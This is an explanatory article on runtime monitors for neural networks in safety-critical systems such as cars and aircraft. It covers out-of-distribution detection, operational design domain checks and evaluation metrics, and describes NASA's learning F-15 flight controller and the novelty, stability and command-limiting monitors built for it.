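# Runtime monitoring of neural networks: detecting abnormal inputs and outputs during operation

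## What a runtime monitor is and why a tested network needs one

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a neural network's inputs or outputs during operation and flags any that fall outside what the developers trained and tested the network for. Examples include a camera image unlike any in the training data, or a detected object that jumps across the road between two frames. Most work on runtime monitors concerns machines that can hurt people, such as cars, aircraft, drones and surgical robots. The idea predates today's large networks (West Virginia University built monitors for NASA's learning flight controller around 2004). It comes from fault tolerance, an older discipline in which engineers assume that some faults will survive testing and plan for the system to get through them safely.

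### What the network does and what testing covers

The monitored network is a chain of functions called layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple function to it, often the ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. The units' results for a given input are called activations, and those of the last layer give the network's output, such as a category, a steering angle or a box around a runway. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. After that, the weights usually stay fixed.

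Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like when training a network, so developers have no full specification to check the finished network against. Instead, they test it on examples they kept back, which normally come from the same collection as the training examples. The test score therefore estimates how often the network errs on similar examples, but it gives little information about how the network performs in fog if the collection contains no photographs of fog.

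Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of the pictures, the output was a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. Testing the networks only on digits would not reveal this problem. The high probabilities come partly from the softmax function, the last step of most classifiers, which converts the final numbers x₁, x₂, … into shares e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ). The shares add up to 1 across the ten digits whatever the picture shows, and the exponential turns a modest lead for one digit into a probability near 1.

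More testing narrows the gap but can't close it, because the space of possible images is too large to validate a whole operating domain, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They also cite an experiment by Haq and colleagues in which simulated driving exposed safety violations that offline tests of the same kind of network had missed. Once the system is in use, nobody supplies the correct answers. A thermostat can compare the room with the set temperature, but a pedestrian detector has no independent record of where the pedestrians are. A monitor therefore has to infer errors from indirect signs, which is the source of nearly every difficulty in the field.

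### Where bad outputs come from

An input can fall outside the **operational design domain**, the written list of conditions under which a system is meant and approved to work. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) divide this domain into parameters with their permitted ranges and relations between parameters, such as the dependence of landing speed on weather. The ranges are often evident, but the relations can be almost impossible to write out beforehand, which is one reason real lists stay incomplete. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network's domain requires a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a roll angle within 10 degrees either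 way, clear daylight and a fully visible runway. They found that only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset for this task met the position and attitude limits.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data the network was trained on, while an in-distribution input resembles that data. An OOD input can lie well inside the operational design domain if the training data covered the domain badly. In a covariate shift, the same things look different, for example because of snow or dusk. In a semantic shift, familiar categories appear with unfamiliar attributes or in odd situations, such as an overturned truck. Ferreira and colleagues treat novelty as a separate case. If a dog crosses the road and the network has no category for dogs, none of its possible outputs is correct.

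There is no sharp boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of a ten-category classifier in steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Someone has to choose the step at which to start calling these images out-of-distribution.

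A network can also make ordinary errors on familiar inputs, perhaps because it fitted noise in its training data or because the case is hard. These errors are common. In the runway study, the network erred on 20.2% of the test images, under a strict criterion for how well the predicted box must match the true one. Dario and colleagues then removed every image that failed a check of either its flight parameters or its general appearance. Errors on the remaining images amounted to 12.7% of the whole test set, more than 60% of all errors. The appearance check used only four properties, so some of those images may have been unusual in ways it could not detect.

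**A faulty sensor or corrupted hardware** can cause errors even in a tested network. Stuck pixels and electronic noise degrade the image before the network receives it. The heaviest noise that Dario and colleagues added raised the share of images with errors to 81.6%. A memory or processor error can also change a number inside the network while the input is perfect. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and no check on the input can reveal it. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) tabulates sixteen monitoring methods, one of which targets silent data corruption. Cheng and colleagues leave hardware faults to conventional safety standards.

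An adversarial input is a normal input that someone has altered to make the network fail. The change may be too small for a person to notice, or it may be physical, such as black lines painted on a road to imitate a lane marking. Ferreira and colleagues expect such inputs to make general-purpose monitors fail too.

These causes overlap, and none of them guarantees an error. A foggy approach can violate the operational design domain and be unlike anything in the training data, and the network may still find the runway. Guérin and colleagues therefore use the term "out-of-model-scope" for any input on which the monitored network gives a wrong answer, whatever the cause and even if the input is not unusual.

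### Score, threshold, alarm, reaction

Nearly all monitors compute a score s(x) for how abnormal the case x is and raise an alarm if s(x) exceeds a threshold t. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) describes this as the common form of OOD detection, and it also fits monitors with other aims. Guérin and colleagues write the monitor's decision as a function m(x) that equals 0 for "accept" and 1 for "reject". Their perfect monitor rejects x exactly when the network's output f(x) differs from the true answer, but nobody can build it because it would need the true answer.

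Methods differ mainly in how they compute s. Most use novelty detection, which learns what normal data look like from normal examples alone and flags the rest, because nobody has a representative sample of future failures. The developer then sets the threshold t using a calibration set of normal data kept out of training. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 1% tolerance for false alarms, the developer chooses t so that ten cases score above it. Christensen and colleagues use such a procedure to decide whether conditions fall within a domain that they reconstruct from recorded data. Their score is instead high for familiar conditions, and they set the threshold from a stated tolerance for wrongly excluding acceptable ones.

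Calibrating a monitor on normal cases controls its false alarms but doesn't measure how many abnormal cases it misses. Lowering the threshold t catches more abnormal cases but also causes more false alarms. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that a monitor so strict that every input triggers a warning makes the network safe but useless.

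An alarm is useful only if something reacts to it. The usual reaction is a fallback, a simpler behaviour or controller that takes over after the alarm. A good fallback is hard to design for systems that steer by camera, because often no controller can work without the network's view of the scene. The system then either hands control to a human, who may take too long to respond, or triggers emergency braking, which Ferreira and colleagues point out may be unsafe on a motorway. Milder reactions include removing noise from the image and switching to a backup sensor.

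The monitor's delay also matters. Cheng and colleagues consider a camera system that processes ten frames a second. A car at 108 km/h travels three metres between frames, so it covers fifteen metres before a monitor that needs five frames can establish that the network has stopped detecting a pedestrian.

### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can sit at four places in the system, and the 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues finds a characteristic weakness at each.

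| Position | What the monitor reads | Example of an alarm | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the network | The input | An image darker than almost all training images | No direct information on which inputs this network gets wrong |
| Inside | The activations | A unit's value leaves the range recorded in training | Results depend on the choice of layer, and the computation can be heavy |
| After | The output | A detected object flickers on and off between frames | The output holds less detail, and its confidence can be high when it is wrong |
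| Around | Other sensors | Laser range measurements contradict the camera result | Works for geometry, hardly for naming categories |

The survey calls all of these external, because engineers can add them to a finished network. It reserves "internal" for networks trained to estimate their own uncertainty or to withhold a prediction, though readers could easily take the term to mean monitors that read activations. A year later, Schotschneider and colleagues exclude such networks and cover only monitors that do not modify the network, arguing that this avoids retraining and preserves certification. They group the monitors by whether they read inputs, internal representations or outputs, and conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks.

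Dario and colleagues sort monitors by threat instead. They call any monitor that reads activations or outputs an out-of-model-scope monitor, even if its inventors presented it as an OOD detector. Their reason is that an odd activation may come from an odd input or from the network's mishandling of an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases. The argument is sound, but as a result the same method has different labels in different papers.

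Monitors also differ in how they connect to the network. In a series arrangement, an input must pass each check before moving to the next stage. Dario and colleagues test the flight parameters first, then the appearance of the image, then run the network, and finally check its activations. Rejecting an image early saves computation, but the checks before the network delay every output. In the parallel arrangement that Schotschneider and colleagues describe, the monitor runs alongside the network and sends its alert separately. This doesn't delay the network, but a bad output can reach the brakes before the alert arrives unless another component holds it back.

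### False alarms, misses and two summary numbers

Suppose ten images reach a monitor, and that someone later labels five of them normal (N) and five abnormal (A). In order of score:

| Score | 5 | 10 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | N | N | A | N | N | A | N | A | A | A |

With the threshold at 48, the monitor flags the images scoring 50, 60, 70, 80 and 95. One of the five normal images is among them, so the false alarm rate, the share of acceptable cases that the monitor flags, is 20%. The monitor misses the abnormal image scoring 30, so the miss rate, the share of abnormal cases it doesn't flag, is also 20%. Raising the threshold to 65 eliminates the false alarms but doubles the miss rate to 40%.

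AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random abnormal case scores as more abnormal than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Five abnormal and five normal images make 25 pairs. The abnormal image at 30 outscores two normal images, the one at 50 outscores four, and each of the other three outscores all five. The abnormal image therefore scores higher in 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 21/25 = 0.84.

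FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of abnormal cases. With only five abnormal cases, the monitor must catch them all, so the threshold must drop below 30. The monitor then also flags the normal images that scored 35, 45 and 60, so FPR95 is 60%. Some papers swap the two classes and report the share of abnormal cases the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. For the same scores, that figure is 40%, so readers have to check each paper's convention before comparing numbers.

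Real monitors can perform much worse than this toy example. When Dario and colleagues ran all their monitors in series on the runway images, counting a wrong output as abnormal, the monitors rejected about 48% of the errors and about 39% of the correct outputs. These percentages are calculated from the study's figures, which are shares of all images. The activation monitor alone rejected about 20% of the errors and 8% of the correct outputs. Dario and colleagues judge the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use. These rates don't account for how rare abnormal cases are in operation, which affects how many alarms are false.

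### What to watch

There are four views of what a monitor should watch: the input, because a network should be trusted only on data like its training data; the activations, because they carry information about how this particular network handles the case; the output, because the rest of the system acts only on that; or the safety of the whole system, because mistaking a tree for a street lamp may change nothing while missing a pedestrian can kill. These views differ on three questions. The first is whether an unusual input means a wrong output. Watching the input makes most sense if it does, but Guérin and colleagues argue that it often does not. The second is what can be guaranteed about a monitor in advance. A fixed rule on distance and roll angle can be verified and certified in a way that a score learned from data may not be. The third is whether test scores predict performance in operation,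 where the abnormal cases are ones that nobody collected and an alarm helps only if the fallback works.

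## The West Virginia University monitors for NASA's learning flight controller

In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter carrying a neural network that kept learning during flight. The project, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. If a control surface jammed or broke off, the network would learn how the aircraft now behaved and the controller would adjust. At West Virginia University, Yan Liu, Sampath Yerramalla, Edgar Fuller, Bojan Cukic and Srikanth Gururajan developed three monitors for this network. They check the data entering the network, whether its learning is settling, and how far each output can be trusted.

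### What the network learned in flight

A flight controller needs stability and control derivatives, which are numbers that describe how the aircraft responds to changes. One example is how strongly the nose pitches for each degree of movement of the stabilators (horizontal tail surfaces that turn as a whole). Williams, in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, describes the first version of the system, in which a pretrained network with fixed weights supplied the derivatives. The network worked like a lookup table, taking the aircraft's speed, its angles to the oncoming air and the positions of its control surfaces as inputs.

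A separate algorithm estimated the same derivatives from the aircraft's motion in flight. The learning network trained on the differences between these estimates and the pretrained values. After damage the differences grow, because the pretrained values still describe an intact aircraft. The estimates were not always accurate, so the algorithm tested each one and attached a validity flag, and the learning network ignored any that failed. NASA also cut the number of estimated derivatives from 26 to 13, because the pilot's inputs moved several control surfaces together and the algorithm could not separate their effects.

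The learning network was a dynamic cell structure, a type of neural network that can add nodes where the existing ones fit the data badly. Each node is a point in the space of flight conditions and stores corrections for the conditions around it. When a training example arrives, the nearest node moves towards it (Kohonen learning) and the connection between the two nearest nodes strengthens (Hebbian learning). NASA chose this design partly because it retains corrections over the long term and can reuse them when the aircraft returns to an earlier flight condition.

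NASA tested this version in flight in the summer of 2003. The network learned from live data, but the controller did not use its corrections, which went only to a recorder and the control room. The learning network had a real error to find, because the pretrained network's training data described an aircraft with square engine nozzles, while the real one had round nozzles. The team discovered this mistake only after flights in 1999, and in 2001 it decided not to retrain the pretrained network so that the mistake could serve as an experiment.

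During a 15-second automated manoeuvre at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, the learning network's output matched the pretrained value for about four seconds, until the first valid estimate arrived. After that, the output followed a smoothed version of the estimates. The largest correction, to the derivative that relates pitching to angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), was more than half the baseline value. Two manoeuvres gave almost the same figure for this correction, 0.0025 and 0.0024, but they gave 0.0017 and 0.0030 for the derivative relating vertical force to angle of attack, so some of the training data were rather uncertain. When Williams put the corrections from the flights into a simulator, the predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best level on the military scale.

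### Why testing the network beforehand was not enough

When a network's weights are fixed, engineers can test the same function that the aircraft will later use. A network that learns in flight changes slightly with every training example, so engineers test the initial function f₀, but the aircraft uses f₁, f₂ and so on, each of which depends on all the sensor data received so far. A complete test would have to cover every possible sequence of flight data, including sequences from damage that nobody has imagined. In *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, Mili, Jiang and colleagues conclude that traditional testing and proof cannot certify such systems, because both rely on assumptions that do not hold for them.

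*An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (2004), by Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues in the West Virginia group, proposed a framework that keeps checking the network during flight. A novelty detector checks the data going into and out of the network, safety monitors keep unsafe adjustments from reaching the controller, and a stability monitor tracks the learning.

Novelty detection is usually justified because most networks are less trustworthy on unusual inputs, but NASA built this one specifically to handle them. A jammed stabilator produces novel data, and the network is supposed to learn from them. A novelty alarm therefore shows that something has happened to the aircraft, but not whether the network is adapting well. The group also needed to monitor the learning and the outputs to check whether it was.

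### Support vector data description

For novelty detection the group used support vector data description (SVDD), a method by David Tax and Robert Duin that encloses normal data in the smallest possible sphere. In its full form, the method chooses a centre a, a radius R and a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each training point xᵢ so as to

minimise R² + C·Σξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ for every i.

The function φ maps a data point into the space where the sphere lies. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which a training point may fall outside the sphere, and the constant C sets the penalty for leaving points out. The detector treats a new point z as normal if ‖φ(z) − a‖² ≤ R² and flags it otherwise.

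Suppose φ leaves the data unchanged and the training data are seven points in the plane: (−5, 0), (−4, 3), (−4, −3), (0, 0), (3, −3), (4, 2) and a stray point at (10, 0), perhaps from a sensor glitch. The smallest circle containing all seven stretches from (−5, 0) to (10, 0), so its centre is (2.5, 0), its radius is 7.5 and R² is 56.25. With slack allowed and C = 0.3, the best circle has its centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 5. The stray point lies outside it with a slack of 100 − 25 = 75. The quantity being minimised, R² plus C times the total slack, is then 25 + 0.3 × 75 = 47.5, which is less than the 56.25 for the larger circle.

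A new point then arrives at (6, 3). Its squared distance from (0, 0) is 36 + 9 = 45, which exceeds 25, so the small circle flags it. Its squared distance from (2.5, 0) is 21.25, so the large circle accepts it, and one bad training point has hidden an abnormal case.

The centre is a weighted sum of the training points, a = Σαᵢxᵢ, where the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and none exceeds C. In the example, the weights are 0.3 for the stray point, 0.2 for (−5, 0) and 0.25 each for (−4, 3) and (−4, −3). The three points inside the circle have weight zero. A detector therefore needs to store only the points on or beyond the boundary, called support objects.

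Flight data rarely form a round cloud, and this is where φ is useful. Liu and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. It stands in for the product of φ(x) and φ(y), so nobody has to compute φ itself. The test for a new point z becomes

1 − 2Σαᵢ K(z, xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R².

Only the middle term depends on z, and it shrinks as z moves away from the support objects. The boundary is a sphere in the space of φ but can follow a curved shape in the original data. (Later one-class detectors replace this fixed mapping with one that a network learns.)

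The version in the 2004 paper leaves out the slack and requires every training point to lie inside the sphere. That is reasonable for clean simulator data, but a glitch in the training data would make it behave like the large circle above. Liu and colleagues instead let the engineer set the distance from the centre at which a point counts as novel. A larger distance gives a coarser boundary and catches fewer outliers, and they say the threshold needs sufficient testing in each application. Speed was also a problem, because the basic method's running time grows with the cube of the number of training points. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, split the data, solved the parts and combined the results, which made the method fast enough for real-time use.

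### What the novelty detector found in the simulator

The group used an F-15 simulator it had built on the architecture of NASA's system. Liu and colleagues recorded 40 seconds of normal flight at 20 frames a second and fitted the boundary to the resulting 800 frames. Each frame held seven numbers: four sensor readings, such as Mach number, and three errors in the derivatives, which are the differences on which the network trains.

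Liu and colleagues then ran two simulated flights of about ten seconds each and injected a failure halfway through, at frame 100. In one, the left stabilator locked at +3 degrees. In the other, the right aileron, a surface on the wing that rolls the aircraft, lost half its area. In both flights the novelty measure reached its highest values after frame 100. The aileron failure, which Liu and colleagues describe as the more substantial damage, produced data further outside the boundary than the locked stabilator.

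These results are encouraging but few. Liu and colleagues present them as plots, without a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a measured delay. They ran each failure once, and the only normal frames in the two test flights were the roughly 100 before each failure. The detector also had an easier task than a monitor on a camera image, because three of its seven numbers already measured how far the aircraft had departed from its expected behaviour, which is close to being a failure signal.

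### Separating transients from failures

A gust or a burst of sensor noise can briefly produce data as novel as those from a broken tail. If the network trained on such data, it would learn to correct a problem that no longer existed. In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) therefore used the novelty detector to filter data before they reached the network. The detector distinguishes brief disturbances from failures by how novel the data are and how long the novelty lasts.

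Suppose a hypothetical monitor measures novelty from 0 to 1 and declares a failure if it stays above 0.7 for ten frames or above 0.95 for three. A gust that raises novelty to 0.8 for four frames meets neither condition, so the filter discards those frames. A jammed stabilator that keeps novelty at 0.8 meets the first condition after ten frames, or half a second at 20 frames a second. More severe damage that keeps novelty at 0.97 meets the second condition after three frames.

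A longer filtering window removes more gusts but delays the alarm. If the filter holds data back until it has classified them, it also delays the learning that is meant to save the aircraft. Because of this conflict, Liu, Cukic and colleagues argued for monitoring on several time scales at once, with an immediate analysis of the learning alongside slower indicators of failure. They report that the detector effectively filtered out transients and detected failures in their study of NASA's system.

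### Monitoring whether the learning settles

Once the filter admits data from a damaged aircraft, the network starts to adapt, and the next danger is that its learning never settles. The group's test for this comes from the work of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov on the stability of physical systems. Let x describe how far a system is from its resting state, and suppose someone finds a function V that meets three conditions:

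- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in a region around the resting state
- V never increases from one time step to the next

Then a system that starts near its resting state stays near it. If V strictly decreases at every step, the system also approaches that state.

Suppose a learner's error halves at every step, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. If V is the squared error, it falls from 64 to 16 to 4 to 1, and the learning settles. If each correction instead overshoots, so that the error goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25, V rises from 1 to 2.25 to about 5.06, and the learning diverges. V is useful because it reduces a system with many dimensions to one number. Liu and colleagues replaced several dozen graphs with four graphs of V.

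Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, proved that several types of network, including the dynamic cell structure, converge within a bounded time, but only when the training data do not change. In flight, new data arrive constantly and damage changes them abruptly, so V can jump even if the learning algorithm works perfectly.

The monitors therefore compute "Lyapunov-like" functions, which have the same form as V but lack its guarantee. The group built four of them for the dynamic cell structure. They compare distances within the network with distances in the training data to measure how well the nodes and their connections represent the aircraft's current behavior. The group kept all four because how strongly each one responds depends on the failure.

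None of the four functions showed a pronounced spike in normal simulated flight, but they spiked when either failure occurred at frame 100. After the stabilator jammed, they returned close to zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the network had accommodated the failure. The functions took longer to settle after the aileron was damaged. Until they settle, Liu and colleagues note, confidence in the network's output falls drastically.

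A low value shows only that the network fits its data, not that the data are right or that the aircraft is safe. Liu and colleagues leave it to an engineer to judge whether the adaptation meets the system's safety requirements. The monitor is also supposed to recognise learning that diverges, but the learning recovered in both runs. The runs therefore show that the functions respond to failures that the novelty detector had already caught, but they don't show whether the functions can distinguish a slow recovery from no recovery.

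In later work by the group, Yerramalla plotted the monitors' trade-off between missed instability and false alarms using ROC curves, the area under which is the AUROC. He also derived a method to predict, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles the network needs to become stable again. An operator could treat learning that takes more cycles than predicted as suspect.

*Stability Monitoring and Analysis of Learning in Adaptive Systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) combines the monitors' results into a single measure of belief. It uses Murphy's rule from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of reasoning that allows some belief to remain undecided. The rule averages the monitors' belief values, then combines the average with itself.

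Suppose one monitor assigns 0.8 to "diverging" and leaves 0.2 undecided, while another assigns 0.4 to "diverging", 0.2 to "stable" and leaves 0.4 undecided. The averages are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. These averages are then combined with themselves by multiplying every pair of beliefs and discarding the contradictory pairs, which total 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.12. Rescaling the rest gives 0.82 for "diverging", 0.08 for "stable" and 0.10 undecided. This treats the monitors' partial agreement as stronger evidence, which is justified only if they are reasonably independent, and functions computed from the same network may not be. Yerramalla and colleagues report that the combined system detected diverging conditions in learning experiments on data from an adaptive flight control system.

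### The validity index

The stability monitors suit a network that trains on one new data point in every control cycle. NASA's system could also learn from a buffer of collected data, but *Monitoring techniques* explains that stability monitors would not be effective in that mode. For buffered learning, the group gave each output a validity index, which *Predicting with Confidence* defines as an estimated confidence interval around the output of a dynamic cell structure.

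Such an interval takes little computation because each node in the network covers a small region of flight conditions. In the simplest version, a node stores the number n of training examples in its region and the spread s of the network's errors on them. The interval extends about 2s/√n in either direction. With a spread of 0.3, nine examples give an interval of ±0.2, and 900 give ±0.02. A wide interval means that the network has had little data in that region or has fitted the data badly.

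Liu reports that the validity index identified poor fits in regions with sparse data or inadequate learning. But any such count can mislead, because old examples may no longer apply. If the aircraft loses part of a wing in a flight condition well covered by the network's training data, 900 examples from the intact aircraft would produce a narrow interval around a wrong answer. The index therefore depends on the novelty detector, or some other signal, to show when earlier examples no longer apply.

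### The confidence tool from NASA Ames

At NASA's Ames Research Center, Pramod Gupta and Johann Schumann developed a similar monitor for the second version of the flight controller, which had a different design. In this version, a fixed mathematical model of the aircraft calculates how to move the control surfaces, and the network adds a correction when the aircraft departs from its intended motion. The network, a type called sigma-pi, multiplies simple functions of its inputs together to form a list of terms B, then outputs their weighted sum, WᵀB.

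Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, treat the weights W as uncertain and use Bayesian statistics to derive a probability distribution over them from the training history. The weights contribute BᵀΣB to the variance of the output, where Σ is the covariance matrix of that distribution. The tool draws a band around the output that should contain the true value with 95% probability, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

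In Gupta and Schumann's simulations, the pilot gave a command after 1.5 seconds. With an intact aircraft, the band widened a little and then narrowed again as the network converged. In two other runs, a control surface jammed at the same moment, at a different angle in each, and the band became much wider. The worse failure was close to the limit of stability, and the output oscillated widely inside a very broad band.

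Gupta, Guenther and colleagues repeated the exercise on the F-15 simulator at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center, with a failure of the canards, the small wings ahead of the main wings. The band was narrow before the failure, broad immediately after it and much narrower during the pilot's later commands. The researchers took the narrowing as a sign that the network was adapting to the failure.

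The Ames tool and the validity index both report uncertainty as an interval around the network's output. The Ames tool calculates it from the uncertainty of the weights, while the validity index uses error statistics from the part of the network that handles the current flight condition. In the Ames simulations, confidence was lowest soon after a failure, so a rule that disconnects the network whenever the interval widens would remove it when the aircraft most needs it. The interval is more useful for judging whether confidence recovers, but Gupta and colleagues give no limit on how long a pilot could safely wait for that.

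### The monitors that flew

Researchers tested the West Virginia monitors and the Ames tool in simulation or on data from the flight control system. The aircraft itself used a simpler safety monitor in the 2003 flights. It scaled the derivatives to values between 0 and 1, combined groups of them into checksums and compared the checksums with a table of known limits. A single large error, or a smaller one that persisted for a set number of frames, would have returned the aircraft to a simpler control mode.

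The risk increased in 2006, when NASA let a neural network alter the aircraft's handling in flight while engineers injected failures through the control system. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes these flights. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) explains how the project protected the pilot in the second version of the system. The network ran on a single processor without a backup, and the main worry was a hardover, an erroneous command that moves a control surface rapidly to an extreme position and holds it there. The pilot also required that switching off the network never change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady flight.

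One monitor disconnected the network when the aircraft left a permitted range. For example, the angle of attack had to stay between −4 and 12 degrees, the speed between Mach 0.55 and 0.95, and the altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. In simulation, this was not enough. After a hardover in pitch, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. After a hardover in roll, the monitor never triggered, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

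The team then added a "floating limiter", which acts on the network's commands before the aircraft has time to respond. It places a moving window around the command, within which the network can move the control surfaces as fast as their actuators allow. The window re-centres on the command slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then restricts the command, signals the network to stop learning and starts a timer. If the command is still at the edge after 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the aircraft returns to its conventional controls.

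| Simulated hardover | Peak vertical acceleration without the floating limiter | With it |
|---|---|---|
| In pitch | About 10.5 g | About 2.3 g |
| After a canard failure | 11 g | About 2.5 g |
| After a stabilator locked | 8.5 g | About 2.5 g |

Without the limiter, the simulated loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit after the canard failure and 150% after the stabilator failure. The limiter kept them well below the team's ceiling of 80%.

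The limiter also raised false alarms. In a few simulated cases, mostly with the most severe failures, it disconnected the network within a few frames of engagement or during a legitimate manoeuvre. The team responded by repeating the simulations with recorded pilot inputs, since a human pilot could compensate for the reduced stability. They also gave the window different drift rates before, during and after a failure. For a stabilator locked in its trimmed position, the permitted drift in pitch rose from 1 degree per second cubed to 50 and then to 90. Larson and colleagues could set these rates according to the type and size of the failure because they were injecting the failures themselves. On an aircraft with unexpected damage, the system would first have to identify the failure.

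In the reported flight result, the left stabilator failed 7.5 seconds into a manoeuvre, and the aircraft's motion closely matched the simulation. This supports the simulator's predictions for that failure, but it doesn't test the limiter against a real hardover.

The second controller also came with a Lyapunov proof that its tracking error and weights would remain bounded. NASA still needed the limiter because a bound in a proof can be far larger than an airframe can tolerate, and the proof doesn't cover faults in the processor that runs the learning algorithm. The limiter restricts what the network can do to the aircraft, without having to estimate whether the data are novel or the learning has converged. Engineers could check it by injecting a hardover at every half second of a manoeuvre, which took 40 simulated runs for a 20-second manoeuvre.

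### NASA's recognition of the research

NASA's Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, which helped to fund the West Virginia work, later honoured Cukic's research with a Tycho Brahe Award and an Outstanding Project Award, according to the University of Houston's *Computer Science Alumnus Appointed Dean of Computing and Informatics at UNC Charlotte*. UNC Charlotte's *Bojan Cukic* mentions only the Tycho Brahe Award. Neither biography dates the awards or names the work that earned them. The author notes in *Monitoring techniques* describe Fuller as a co-recipient of the Tycho Brahe Award in 2005 and Yerramalla as a co-recipient, without a year.

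No known NASA notice confirms a 2004 date or a citation for these monitors in particular. The Institute of Navigation has a separate award of the same name, and its 2004 Tycho Brahe Award went to Glenn Lightsey for his work on GPS receivers for spacecraft.

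## The case for watching the input

Supporters of watching the input argue that testing gives little information about how a network will perform in conditions missing from the test images. They therefore want the system to reject any input from untested conditions before the network acts on it, even if the network might have handled it correctly.

Such a check doesn't need access to the network. An aircraft maker that buys a sealed network from a supplier can still measure altitude and the brightness of each image. The check also doesn't need examples of the network's errors, which are scarce if the network is good. Ferreira and colleagues note that this independence makes the engineering easier. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) add that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency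 (EASA) requires developers to monitor both the operational design domain and OOD inputs.

### Checks against the operational design domain

Torens and colleagues built such checks for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. Its network searched images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad, and the aircraft had to abort the landing if anyone was there. The team set limits for the aircraft and narrower limits for the network.

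| Condition | Limit for the aircraft | Limit for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Location | The test airfield | Four overlapping zones of the airfield, depending on the phase of the mission |

At 80 metres the aircraft may keep flying, but the system should no longer rely on the person detector. A person photographed from 50 metres covers about a sixth as many pixels as from 20 metres, because the image shrinks by a factor of 2.5 in both width and height. Higher speeds blur the image, and a tilted camera shows people from another angle. The location limit keeps the background plain, without trees, streets or cars. The team chose these limits using the available training data and engineering judgement, so they reflect the data it had rather than the point at which the network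 begins to fail.

Weather is harder to check, because few systems carry a sensor for fog. Dario and colleagues could not check the weather in their runway study because the dataset did not record it. Developers can instead measure properties of the image itself. Torens and colleagues used brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges and entropy. A common formula for entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of pixels with brightness level k. A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, and an image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1. Thick fog usually lowers both the entropy and the amount of edges.

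Each property has two sets of limits. Fixed limits remove images that are too dark or blurred to use, and limits taken from the training data remove images that are usable but unlike those the network learned from. Every extra check also adds false alarms. Four checks that each exclude the most extreme 1% of normal images can together exclude up to 4%.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a runtime monitor combined with a network that steers an unmanned aircraft along the middle of a runway. According to Torens and colleagues, the monitor has fixed bounds for conditions such as the time of day, fuzziness and dirt, and it can switch to another network or a conventional controller. A check that triggers only at the limit leaves little time for such a switch, so *Runtime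 Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes monitors that learn to predict, from a sequence of observations, whether the system is about to leave its domain.

From their flight tests, Torens and colleagues conclude that monitoring the domain can support both the network's performance and the safety of the operation.

### Learning the permitted region from data

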